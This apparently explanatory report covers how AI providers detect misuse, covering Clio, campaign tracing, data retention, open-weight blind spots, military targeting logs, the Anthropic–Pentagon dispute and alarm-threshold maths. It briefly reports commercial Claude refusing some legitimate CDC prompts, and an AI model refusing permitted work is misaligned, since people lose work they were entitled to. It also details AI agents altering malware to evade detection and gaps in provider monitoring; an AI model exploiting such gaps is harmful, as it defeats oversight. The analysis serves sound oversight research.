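Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic (2026), research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR used it in spring 2026 for their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic checked each category by hand before sharing it. When a category reveals violations of the rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team as a lead for enforcement.

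An outside audit found no way to identify users in the pilot's data. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial medical conversations in a local copy of Clio, and they do not believe the audit rules out such an attack. The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and that such errors are hard to spot when nobody may read the originals for privacy reasons.

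### Tracing a campaign across accounts

After finding a suspicious account or group, investigators look for other accounts that share something with it, such as a prompt, a tool, a server or a set of targets. They also compare their findings with reports by security companies and governments, which may describe the same attackers from the victims' side.

Two accounts that control the same server almost certainly belong together. Similar approaches and objectives are a reasonable basis for linking accounts, but they leave more room for error because criminals copy each other. Anthropic relied on these similarities to connect suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, who each used their own tools and ways of working.

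Investigating misuse takes time, and the misuse may continue meanwhile. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation in which attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, while banning accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

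Few cases can receive this much attention when millions of accounts are banned in half a year. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

#### A Russian espionage group

The espionage group Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which broke into government mailboxes, shows how much users can do before they are banned. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments have tied to Russian intelligence.

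The group had automated much of its work with Claude. AI agents registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, altered it until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust these workflows.

By the time Anthropic stopped the activity, the group had taken data that closing accounts could not recover. It had taken mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records and data on more than half a million companies from a North African government technology authority.

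Anthropic's account of the case omits the start date and the signal that first exposed the group, so an outsider cannot tell how quickly the monitoring worked or which check succeeded. The detection still had some value, because Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

#### Influence campaigns from Russia and Iran

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in a report called *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The Iranian one used seven invented journalists to place articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran.

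The Russian operators revealed an unusual amount about their campaign. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about what they had done, so OpenAI could read their own account of the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were trying to save work and that this "helped get them caught". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation in which users had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery.

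Such reports are useful but unreliable evidence. OpenAI found that the Russians had claimed credit for events they did not cause. Usage records show what someone typed into the model, but investigators needed other sources to find out whether it was true. The records also left out much of the campaign. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was the staff's own research, not generated with AI.

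The bans came after both campaigns had reached an audience. In Peru, the Russian operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish report about it led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban for people who declare support for Bandera. Some of the campaign's other false claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

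Antoniuk reported that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles from the Iranian campaign, published under the names of invented journalists in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. When NPR asked the US site Daily Kos about one of these journalists, the posts were still online. The campaign's social media comments had attracted little attention, so the late detection mattered more for the articles.

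A polished article about foreign policy is hard to recognise as misuse, since real journalists ask for the same help. The sign of misuse is that one group is writing under seven names. A provider may need months of records from several accounts to notice this, which is one reason the retention period matters.

### What the provider sees and how long it keeps it

The amount of evidence available depends on how someone accesses the model. A person may use the provider's own chatbot, or a developer may build the model into another product through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Some large customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider generally does not store their requests or the model's replies. Anthropic's terms are as follows.

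| Type of access | What Anthropic can see | What it keeps | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | The conversation and the account data | Deleted chats for up to 30 days; chats for up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training on them | Anthropic |
| Business products and developer access | Requests under the customer's account or key | Flagged requests and replies for up to 2 years; classifier scores for up to 7 years | The customer |
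| Zero data retention | Each request while the model handles it | Classifier results; content only to comply with the law or combat misuse | The customer |

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from the user's history immediately and from its own storage within 30 days. Anthropic keeps business customers' material much longer if a classifier flags it as a violation. Even if the flag is a false alarm and nobody acts on it, the conversation may stay on file for two years and the classifier's score for seven.

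The rule also limits what investigators can reconstruct. If a user deletes chats that no classifier has flagged, those chats are gone a month later. An operation that ran for 15 months could leave behind only its recent conversations and those already flagged. Conversations that mattered only as part of a pattern would be the most likely to disappear.

#### Developers and their users

With developer access, the provider's customer is often a company whose own users write the requests. A company that runs a homework helper, for example, may send requests from 50,000 pupils under one key. Unless the company attaches a code for each pupil, all the requests appear to come from one customer, and the provider cannot build a history for any pupil. Only the company knows who the pupils are, so in practice it has to monitor them.

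OpenAI points developers towards tools for doing this, including PDQ, collections of hashes from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity), and classifiers from Thorn and Google. But a small company may not have the staff to follow up alarms from such tools, so its users may get less scrutiny than users of the provider's own chatbot.

Sharing a key among many users also makes stolen use harder to detect. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The attacker switched between keys so that the requests would blend in with those of the rightful owners. To catch this, the provider has to notice a change in the kind of requests a customer makes.

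#### Zero data retention

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that under this arrangement the company does not store prompts or responses after the model has answered. The classifiers can still score each message as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its rules. But Clio's safety version excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with such agreements. If a message is not flagged at the time, Anthropic cannot re-examine it later with a better classifier or in light of a new lead.

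The agreement covers Anthropic's main developer interface and, for organisations that use it on certain terms, its coding tool. It does not cover Console and Workbench, the web tools where developers try out prompts. If a hospital employee tests a prompt there with a real patient's details, those details could be stored even though the hospital assumes that none of its data are.

According to IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for two powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, since 9 June 2026, even for organisations that otherwise have zero retention. This suggests that Anthropic does not consider scores alone sufficient when a model could do serious damage. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a recent alarm but too short to uncover a slow campaign of misuse.

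Organisations with zero retention have to do more of the work of detecting misuse themselves, because their own logs may be the only record of what an employee asked. Anthropic offers businesses a Compliance API for reviewing their staff's use, which stores transcripts of some sessions for six years by default. But it does not capture sessions on employees' own machines when zero retention applies to those sessions.

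Data retention terms vary between companies, and general descriptions of monitoring are a poor guide to them. OpenAI's moderation page and Google's enforcement page give no retention periods. Someone choosing between OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic should ask each company for separate retention periods for ordinary content, flagged content and classifier scores, and ask which models and products a zero-retention agreement does not cover.

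### Models that users run themselves

All these checks depend on requests passing through a provider's computers. Some developers, however, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. A person who runs such an open-weight model on their own computer sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no account to close and no conversations to search. If the developer supplied monitoring software with the model, the user could delete it.

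The exception is when someone rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host receives the requests and could monitor them much as Anthropic or OpenAI does. But someone who expects monitoring can rent a bare server instead and install the model there.

The main blind spot in detection from usage records is misuse on models that providers don't monitor. Threat reports describe only the misuse that providers found on models they monitor, so they cannot show how much takes place elsewhere, or how many banned users carry on with a downloaded model. A fall in detected misuse could mean that there is less misuse or that it has moved to unmonitored models.

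A provider that monitors its model may still see only part of an operation that uses it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. If an operator plans a campaign on a private model and uses ChatGPT only to correct the English in its posts, OpenAI sees the posts but none of the planning.

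OpenAI also observed that these groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. Those services keep their own records, as do the mail servers that attackers break into. When the model runs on a private computer, detection depends on the companies and victims who hold those records.

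## Recording how weapons and military AI systems are used

When an armed force runs an AI model on its own network, the developer may see none of the requests, much as when someone runs a downloaded model at home. The force holds any record of what soldiers did with the model, as well as whatever its weapons record. Outsiders who want to know whether soldiers misused the model or the weapons depend on what the equipment stored and whether the force lets them read it.

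### Detecting a draw, an aim and a shot

Yardarm's discontinued grip sensor shows how a weapon can record its own use. Smithsonian Magazine describes a unit about the size of a matchbook that fitted inside the grip of a Glock pistol. It contained an accelerometer to measure changes in motion, a gyroscope to measure rotation and a magnetometer that worked as a compass. It also held a processor, a battery and a Bluetooth radio.

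A pistol in a hip holster points at the ground. The software can calculate the barrel's angle from the accelerometer, which registers gravity as well as movement. When an officer draws and aims, the gyroscope registers the turn, the barrel comes up to roughly level, and the compass gives its direction. The software has to ignore the tilt of a holstered pistol when the officer sits down.

According to Shute and Mecray, police officers in Phoenix and Dallas must report each time they draw a weapon on a person. A grip sensor could confirm when an officer drew the weapon, but it cannot detect whether anyone was in front of the muzzle.

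A shot produces a much sharper signal than a draw, but it is hard to tell from a knock. A simple program could separate the two in three steps. It would ignore any jolt below a set strength. It would then check the direction, because recoil drives the gun backwards along the line of the barrel, while a dropped gun can land on any side. Finally, it would check the timing, because the slide of a semi-automatic pistol moves back and then forward within a fraction of a second, so a shot should produce two jolts close together. Working the slide by hand produces the same two movements, which may be why instructors caused the phantom shots that American Cop reported.

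Engineers can also use machine learning, training a classifier on labeled recordings of many shots and knocks instead of writing these rules themselves. With either method, a stricter test produces fewer false counts but may miss a real shot. Shute and Mecray repeated manufacturers' claims without testing them, so their review does not show how often a product makes either mistake.

Sensors can also sit in other places, where they detect different things.

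| Position of the sensor | Drawing | Pointing | Firing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In or on the weapon | Yes, in some designs | Yes, in some designs | Yes, in most designs | No known product alerts a dispatcher in real time |
| In the holster | Yes | No | No | Gives no sign of what happened after the draw |
| In a body camera | Only through a holster sensor | Only if the video shows it | Only as sound and picture | Someone has to find the shots in the recording |
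| On the wrist or body | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Mostly still in research |
| On a street or building | No | No | Yes | Cannot tell whether a police weapon fired |

Holster sensors are the most widely used devices for detecting when a gun is drawn. Axon's sensor can start the body cameras of both the wearer and other officers nearby. Microphones on buildings detect gunshots and often alert dispatchers, but they cannot identify the gun. A wrist sensor would be better than one in the grip because it would link a shot to the wearer rather than to a pistol that someone else might have picked up. The watchmaker Suunto already sells a hunting watch that recognises the recoil of rifles and shotguns.

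Shute and Mecray concluded that no single product could detect the use of a weapon, document it and report it to dispatchers. Sensors inside the weapon could record the most, but they were barely available as of June 2024, the cutoff for the review's product information. ShotDot was on sale for certain Glock pistols, but it did not record the gun's location or direction. Armaments Research Company (ARC), a US firm, had patented a pistol insert that would record both, as well as the shots. ARC blamed a lack of money for the delay and expected a limited launch in 2024 or 2025. Later company announcements describe work for the US Army and Air Force, including a four-year Air Force contract worth $15 million, but do not indicate that the police version has gone on sale.

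A police agency can instead combine products, such as a holster sensor to start the camera and ShotDot to count the shots. But the products have to work together. In a 2023 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, three holster sensors generally met expectations, but opinions differed on how easily they paired with the cameras. The clocks also have to agree. If an officer fires three times in one second and the camera's clock is two seconds off, an investigator cannot match the shots to the video using timestamps alone.

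### Shot counters in armies

Armies have bought similar sensors mainly to maintain their guns. The Israeli company Secubit makes a counter that fits inside a rifle's pistol grip. In *Secubit offering small arms-hosted situational awareness system* (2019), White reported that several armed forces, including Sweden's, used the company's technology to support maintenance. The US Special Operations Command was connecting it to the software its troops use to follow a battle.

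Armaments Research Company (ARC) offered the US Army much the same benefits. According to its press release, *Army’s New Next Generation Squad Weapon Program to Launch ARC’s Weapons Intelligence*, the first deliveries of the army's new rifles and machine guns would include ARC's round counter and inventory system. The company promised fewer failures, longer-lasting weapons, lower costs and a better idea of whether a unit was ready to deploy. It did not list investigating unlawful shootings among the benefits.

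Maintenance and investigation require different records. Suppose a rifle's counter shows that it fired 30 rounds between Monday and Friday. A technician can use that figure to plan when to replace the barrel, but an investigator would also need the time of each shot and the name of whoever carried the rifle to tell whether a soldier fired the rounds on a range or at a checkpoint.

Secubit's hardware could supply part of this. It can report muzzle velocity, barrel temperature and the position of the safety catch, and the company's chief executive told White that it could also identify the direction of fire. An army that already owns such counters might therefore need new rules more than new equipment. It would have to store each shot separately, keep a reliable list of who carried which weapon, and decide who may read the data. Soldiers would have reason to object if they accepted the device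 as a maintenance tool and the army then used its data as evidence against them without notice.

### AI systems that suggest targets

A shot log records a decision one person made in a moment, but a decision to bomb a building can develop over days, and software may influence it long before anyone releases a weapon.

AI decision support systems give people information for military targeting decisions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that these systems can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy movements, or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A false identification by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

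Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. The decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. A log that begins when a pilot receives coordinates would therefore leave out much of the software's influence on that decision.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how widespread military AI systems have become. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. British forces tried a prototype called ASGARD in a 2025 exercise in Estonia, and its backers said it cut the time to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. In the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude built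 in, to help identify priority targets and select munitions.

Some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran on overreliance on AI, while senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale. Both claims could be true, but outsiders cannot check either without records of individual strikes that show what the software recommended and how people responded.

### What a strike log has to hold

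Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that investigators must be able to audit these systems at every stage, from developing a target to assessing the strike. They do not list the entries an audit log would need, but these can be inferred from the questions an investigator would ask.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, imagine an AI system that analyses satellite images and labels a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat and patterns of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes. Hours later, aid organisations report that it was a shelter for displaced families. The entries in the middle column below are invented additions to their example.

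| What to record | Entry in this case | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The data on the approver's screen, with their age | A four-day-old satellite image and a heat map | Whether the approver could have noticed the families |
| Other relevant data the force held | A list of shelters, which another office had updated two days earlier | Whether the force had the information but failed to pass it on |
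| The recommendation in its original wording | "Weapons store, 87 percent confidence" | Whether the software or a person made the identification |
| The version of the model, its instructions and its settings | Version number and the full text of the prompt | Whether the same error could affect other targets |
| The time of each step | Recommendation opened at 09:14:05, strike approved at 09:14:31 | How long the approver looked at this screen |
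| Everyone who approved or could have objected | One analyst and one commander, no legal adviser | Who had the authority to stop the strike |
| The estimate of civilians present, with its source | None expected, according to a pre-war property register | Whether anyone checked an obviously outdated source |
| What happened afterwards | Aid organisation's report received at 13:40, no review opened | Whether the force responded to evidence of a mistake |

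Investigators need the force's other data to work out where the failure lay, but these data are easy to leave out because they never appeared on the approver's screen. If nobody in the force knew about the shelter, investigators have to ask whether someone should have found out. If another office knew, the failure lay in how the force connected its systems, and the approver may have acted reasonably on what the screen showed.

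The log has to keep the original output, particularly for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. An investigator who enters the prompt again a month later may get a cautious reply and wrongly conclude that the approver ignored a warning.

A system's version is hard to record precisely. Anthropic submitted evidence on this in a lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Claude model does not change by itself once it is in use, and any change requires a new model. A version number therefore reliably identifies the model, but not the data feeds, written instructions and display around it, which can all change overnight. Assaad and Dorsey add that some machine learning systems do change in use, and that their purpose can change too. Maven began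 as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting.

A log of strikes alone would also leave out the recommendations that people rejected. It would show that an officer approved 40 strikes, but not whether the system had recommended 41 targets or 400. Keeping the rejected recommendations shows how critically people treated the software and helps engineers find the mistakes that people caught.

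### Can a log prove that someone made a judgement?

Commanders can incur criminal liability for ordering or assisting in war crimes, or for knowingly failing to prevent or punish them. A log could help most in proving what a commander knew. Suppose three reports had warned a commander that the system mistook shelters for weapons stores. A log could show when the commander opened each report and that the system stayed in use afterwards. Without it, a prosecutor might have only the testimony of people with reasons to protect themselves or their superiors.

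The objection is that the log records the same click whether the officer weighed the evidence or pressed the button out of habit. People tend to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person can become a "passive approver" of what the system recommends. Scharf and Bazzy write that the design of a display may lead people to accept recommendations uncritically. If an officer approved a strike this way, the log would document human control that hardly existed, and it might help a military defend a strike that nobody had really considered.

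The objection is correct that a reader can't tell from a single entry how carefully an officer reviewed a building. An officer who spent twenty-six seconds on one screen may have been careless, or may have studied the building for an hour the day before. A box for written reasons would help a little, but busy people soon paste the same sentence each time.

Many log entries together are better evidence than one. If an officer approved 398 of 400 recommendations, usually within half a minute and without opening the source images, a court could reasonably doubt that the officer was checking them. An officer who rejected 60 and often asked for newer images was probably exercising judgement. An armed force could also include known false targets in its exercises to measure how many its approvers catch. Neither the logs nor the exercises would prove what someone was thinking during a particular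 strike.

The records may reveal more about the people who set the pace. If a headquarters sends one officer 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, the officer has an average of one minute for each. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses to shorten the time for verification cannot use the resulting pressure to excuse skipping precautions. Records of the orders, staffing and number of recommendations would show who made that choice. A log that names only the approver could leave a junior officer to answer for a superior's decision.

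Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the people who control them. Under their proposal, developers and procurement officials could count as commanders, as military officers do. A court would need a log that includes the software's version and known faults to establish who knew about a fault and could have corrected it. The proposal extends existing doctrine beyond human subordinates, and even a good log cannot settle whether judges should accept that extension.

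No public evidence shows how well this works. Reports describe the systems and the number of targets, but not how long US operators spent on each recommendation in Iran or how many they rejected. Without those figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether the people approving strikes were checking the software or deferring to it.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic was much less well placed to notice misuse at the Pentagon than among its other customers, whom it can monitor. In late 2024, according to Scientific American, the company made Claude available on a Palantir platform that could handle information classified up to "secret". Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

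The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the following undisputed facts about Anthropic's control over its models. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and the tool cannot block a request. Once a model is in use, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. It has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is a contractual limit.

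The Pentagon's copy of Claude produced operator telemetry, but the supplier did not receive it. There is no public information about who in the government reads the risk scores or whether anyone has ever acted on one.

This became important when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over their contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends these restrictions on the grounds that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

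On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The Pentagon argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

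Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's actions. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in a case about a designation under a separate law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One of the three judges dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s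 Case Next?*, 2026).

The litigation over whether the government could exclude Anthropic leaves open how a supplier could check compliance with its terms. The restriction on autonomous warfare is hard to check because very different uses can have the same contract and organisation chart. If an officer studies each of Claude's recommendations before a strike, Claude is supporting a human decision. If an officer approves every one within three seconds, the process comes close to automatic targeting. Telling these apart would require the approval times and rejected recommendations in the strike log, and Anthropic could not even see the prompts.

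The court record suggests that a supplier can also hear about military use secondhand. Such reports can start a dispute, but they are a poor basis for checking whether a customer is complying with its contract. In one episode, a Pentagon official stated that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

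### What OpenAI's agreement adds

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and presented it as easier to enforce. The company's three red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud, the company controls its own safety systems, and OpenAI employees with security clearance stay "in the loop".

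When a model runs in the cloud rather than on a drone or a soldier's computer, some uses become impractical, because a weapon that loses its connection also loses the model. Running in the cloud also lets OpenAI run classifiers on requests and refuse some of them, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If the safeguards work as OpenAI describes, it can enforce its limits rather than rely only on written promises.

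But a cloud connection does not guarantee that the supplier can see how its model is used. Claude also reached classified users through a partner's cloud platform, and Anthropic could not access Claude's risk scores there. Oversight depends on who operates the computers, who receives an alarm and who can override a refusal. OpenAI's phrase "in the loop" could describe an employee who reads suspicious requests or an engineer who helps soldiers use the software, and these roles provide very different amounts of oversight.

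A supplier also needs clear terms before it can check whether they are being followed. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that OpenAI staff, when pressed, could not point to the clause that prohibited collecting and analysing data in bulk. One of them replied that OpenAI and the Pentagon both understood this to be prohibited, and promised more details. Transformer suggests that control over the safety systems may be OpenAI's best argument. That is plausible, but a classifier also needs a definition of the surveillance it should detect. If the Pentagon regards a request as lawful intelligence work and OpenAI regards it as mass surveillance, better monitoring will reveal the disagreement sooner but won't resolve it.

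### Governments, suppliers and inspectors

The first argument for leaving these decisions to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and legislators can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The worry has some basis. According to the Pentagon official's account of a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, but a force in combat has good reason not to want to call a company for an exception.

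Commercial safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths before anyone fixed it. Sending prompts to a supplier would also give foreign spies another place to look for them, and the prompts might reveal which targets a force was considering.

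Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The remaining disagreement is about whether a supplier may exclude such areas and what happens if it cannot check whether the customer complies.

Suppliers have a good argument for wanting to check how their models are used, since they have tested them and may know better than the customer where they fail. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A limit on unreliable uses offers no protection if the customer can ignore it unnoticed. The argument would be stronger if courts adopted Scharf and Bazzy's proposal, because a developer could then face prosecution over uses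 it had no way of seeing.

A contract can let a supplier see how a customer uses its system without giving the supplier live access or the power to stop an operation. The Pentagon could, for example, give Anthropic a quarterly count of high risk scores by category, without any prompts. That would reveal little about operations and would leave every decision with the military. But Anthropic would have to trust that the count was accurate, and could not tell from it whether a particular request had broken the terms.

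An independent inspector with security clearance could examine the records behind such a count. The inspector could work for a parliament, a court or an inspector general, an official who investigates a government department from within. For Claude Gov, the inspector could check a random sample of prompts, including some with low scores, against the contract. For targeting, the inspector could compare approval times, rejected recommendations and estimates of civilian harm across many strikes. The supplier would learn whether the military had kept to the terms without seeing its secrets.

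Human Rights Watch urges states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing military AI after operations. These reviews cannot prevent deaths in the strikes they examine, and Human Rights Watch does not consider audits enough to justify continued use. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have put several safeguards in place, including meaningful human control and traceable systems.

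Inspection is still the most promising of these arrangements for checking secret uses, because it does not require the public to trust either the military or a company with a commercial interest. But a government would normally appoint the inspector and decide which records to hand over, and an inspector who reports to the commanders under investigation would add little. The inspector would need the right to choose the sample, see the original logs rather than summaries, and tell legislators when the military refuses access. The military would also have to start keeping the logs before the first strike, because an inspector cannot recover what an approver's screen showed if nobody saved it.

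## Setting the alarm threshold when misuse is rare

Most monitoring systems produce a score, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a message is to break the rules or the number of seconds a driver has looked down, and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more lawful users. When misuse is rare, lawful users so outnumber misusers that even a very accurate detector flags mostly lawful users.

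### Precision and the base rate

An alarm's precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of misuse that sets off the alarm) and the false positive rate *f* (the share of legitimate use that sets it off). Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence. A detector flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Staff then review every flagged account. They keep 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones.

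| Stage | Planners | Everyone else | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

Fewer than one in 100 of the detector's alarms is real. Even if it caught all 1,000 planners, its precision would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99 percent. For half its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 90 percent of planners could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 lawful users. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate also limits how well software can detect computer break-ins, and that a low enough rate may be unattainable.

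The same problem is delaying the US rule on impaired driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. NHTSA warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That range seems too low, since 0.1 percent of 227 billion is 227 million. If a car classified 99.9 percent of both sober and impaired drivers correctly, about 64 percent of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to that accuracy.

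A false positive rate means little without its unit, such as per user or per message. At 0.1 percent per message, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Running several detectors raises the overall rate. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run a number of classifiers at once, each detecting a specific kind of harm. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of messages would together flag 1 percent.

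### What human review costs

Review raises the precision in the example from under 1 percent to 45 percent, but staff have to open about 101,000 accounts, or about 125 for every planner they confirm. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Strangers also read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who were planning nothing, such as a crime novelist or someone venting about a former boss.

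The 45 percent precision also depends on reviewers staying careful when only one flagged account in 112 is a real case. If they upheld 5 percent of the false alarms instead of 1 percent, precision would fall to 14 percent. They might also start dismissing real cases out of habit. Even without these lapses, 190 of the 1,000 planners get through, 100 because the detector missed them and 90 because reviewers dismissed them.

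Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer security, where acting on every signal is costly if few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In the example, if the service acted only after a second alarm on the same account, and the two alarms were independent, it would flag 810 planners and about 100 other people. Its precision would be 89 percent without anyone reading a conversation.

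In practice, alarms from the same user are seldom independent. A novelist who sets off the detector with one chapter will probably set it off again with the next. Waiting for more alarms also gives someone planning violence time to act, so the approach is better suited to spam.

### When an alarm justifies action

Whether 45 percent is good enough depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the cost of acting against someone innocent and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

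p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Assumed costs | Act if the probability of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard chime | Missing a dangerous glance is 50 times as bad as a needless chime | 2% |
| Account ban for spam | A wrongful ban is 3 times as bad as letting a spammer carry on | 75% |
| Police visit | Missing a planner is 250 times as bad as a needless visit | 0.4% |

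Sounding a chime requires little certainty because a mistaken chime barely bothers the driver. Banning a user for spam requires much more certainty, since a wrongly banned user may lose paid work, while one more spammer does limited damage.

A police visit has the lowest threshold because the harm it might prevent is so large. The ratio of 250 comes from assuming that an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit, that one planner in 20 would carry out an attack, and that a visit would stop half of those attacks. The last two assumptions are needed because *M* should include only harm that acting would prevent.

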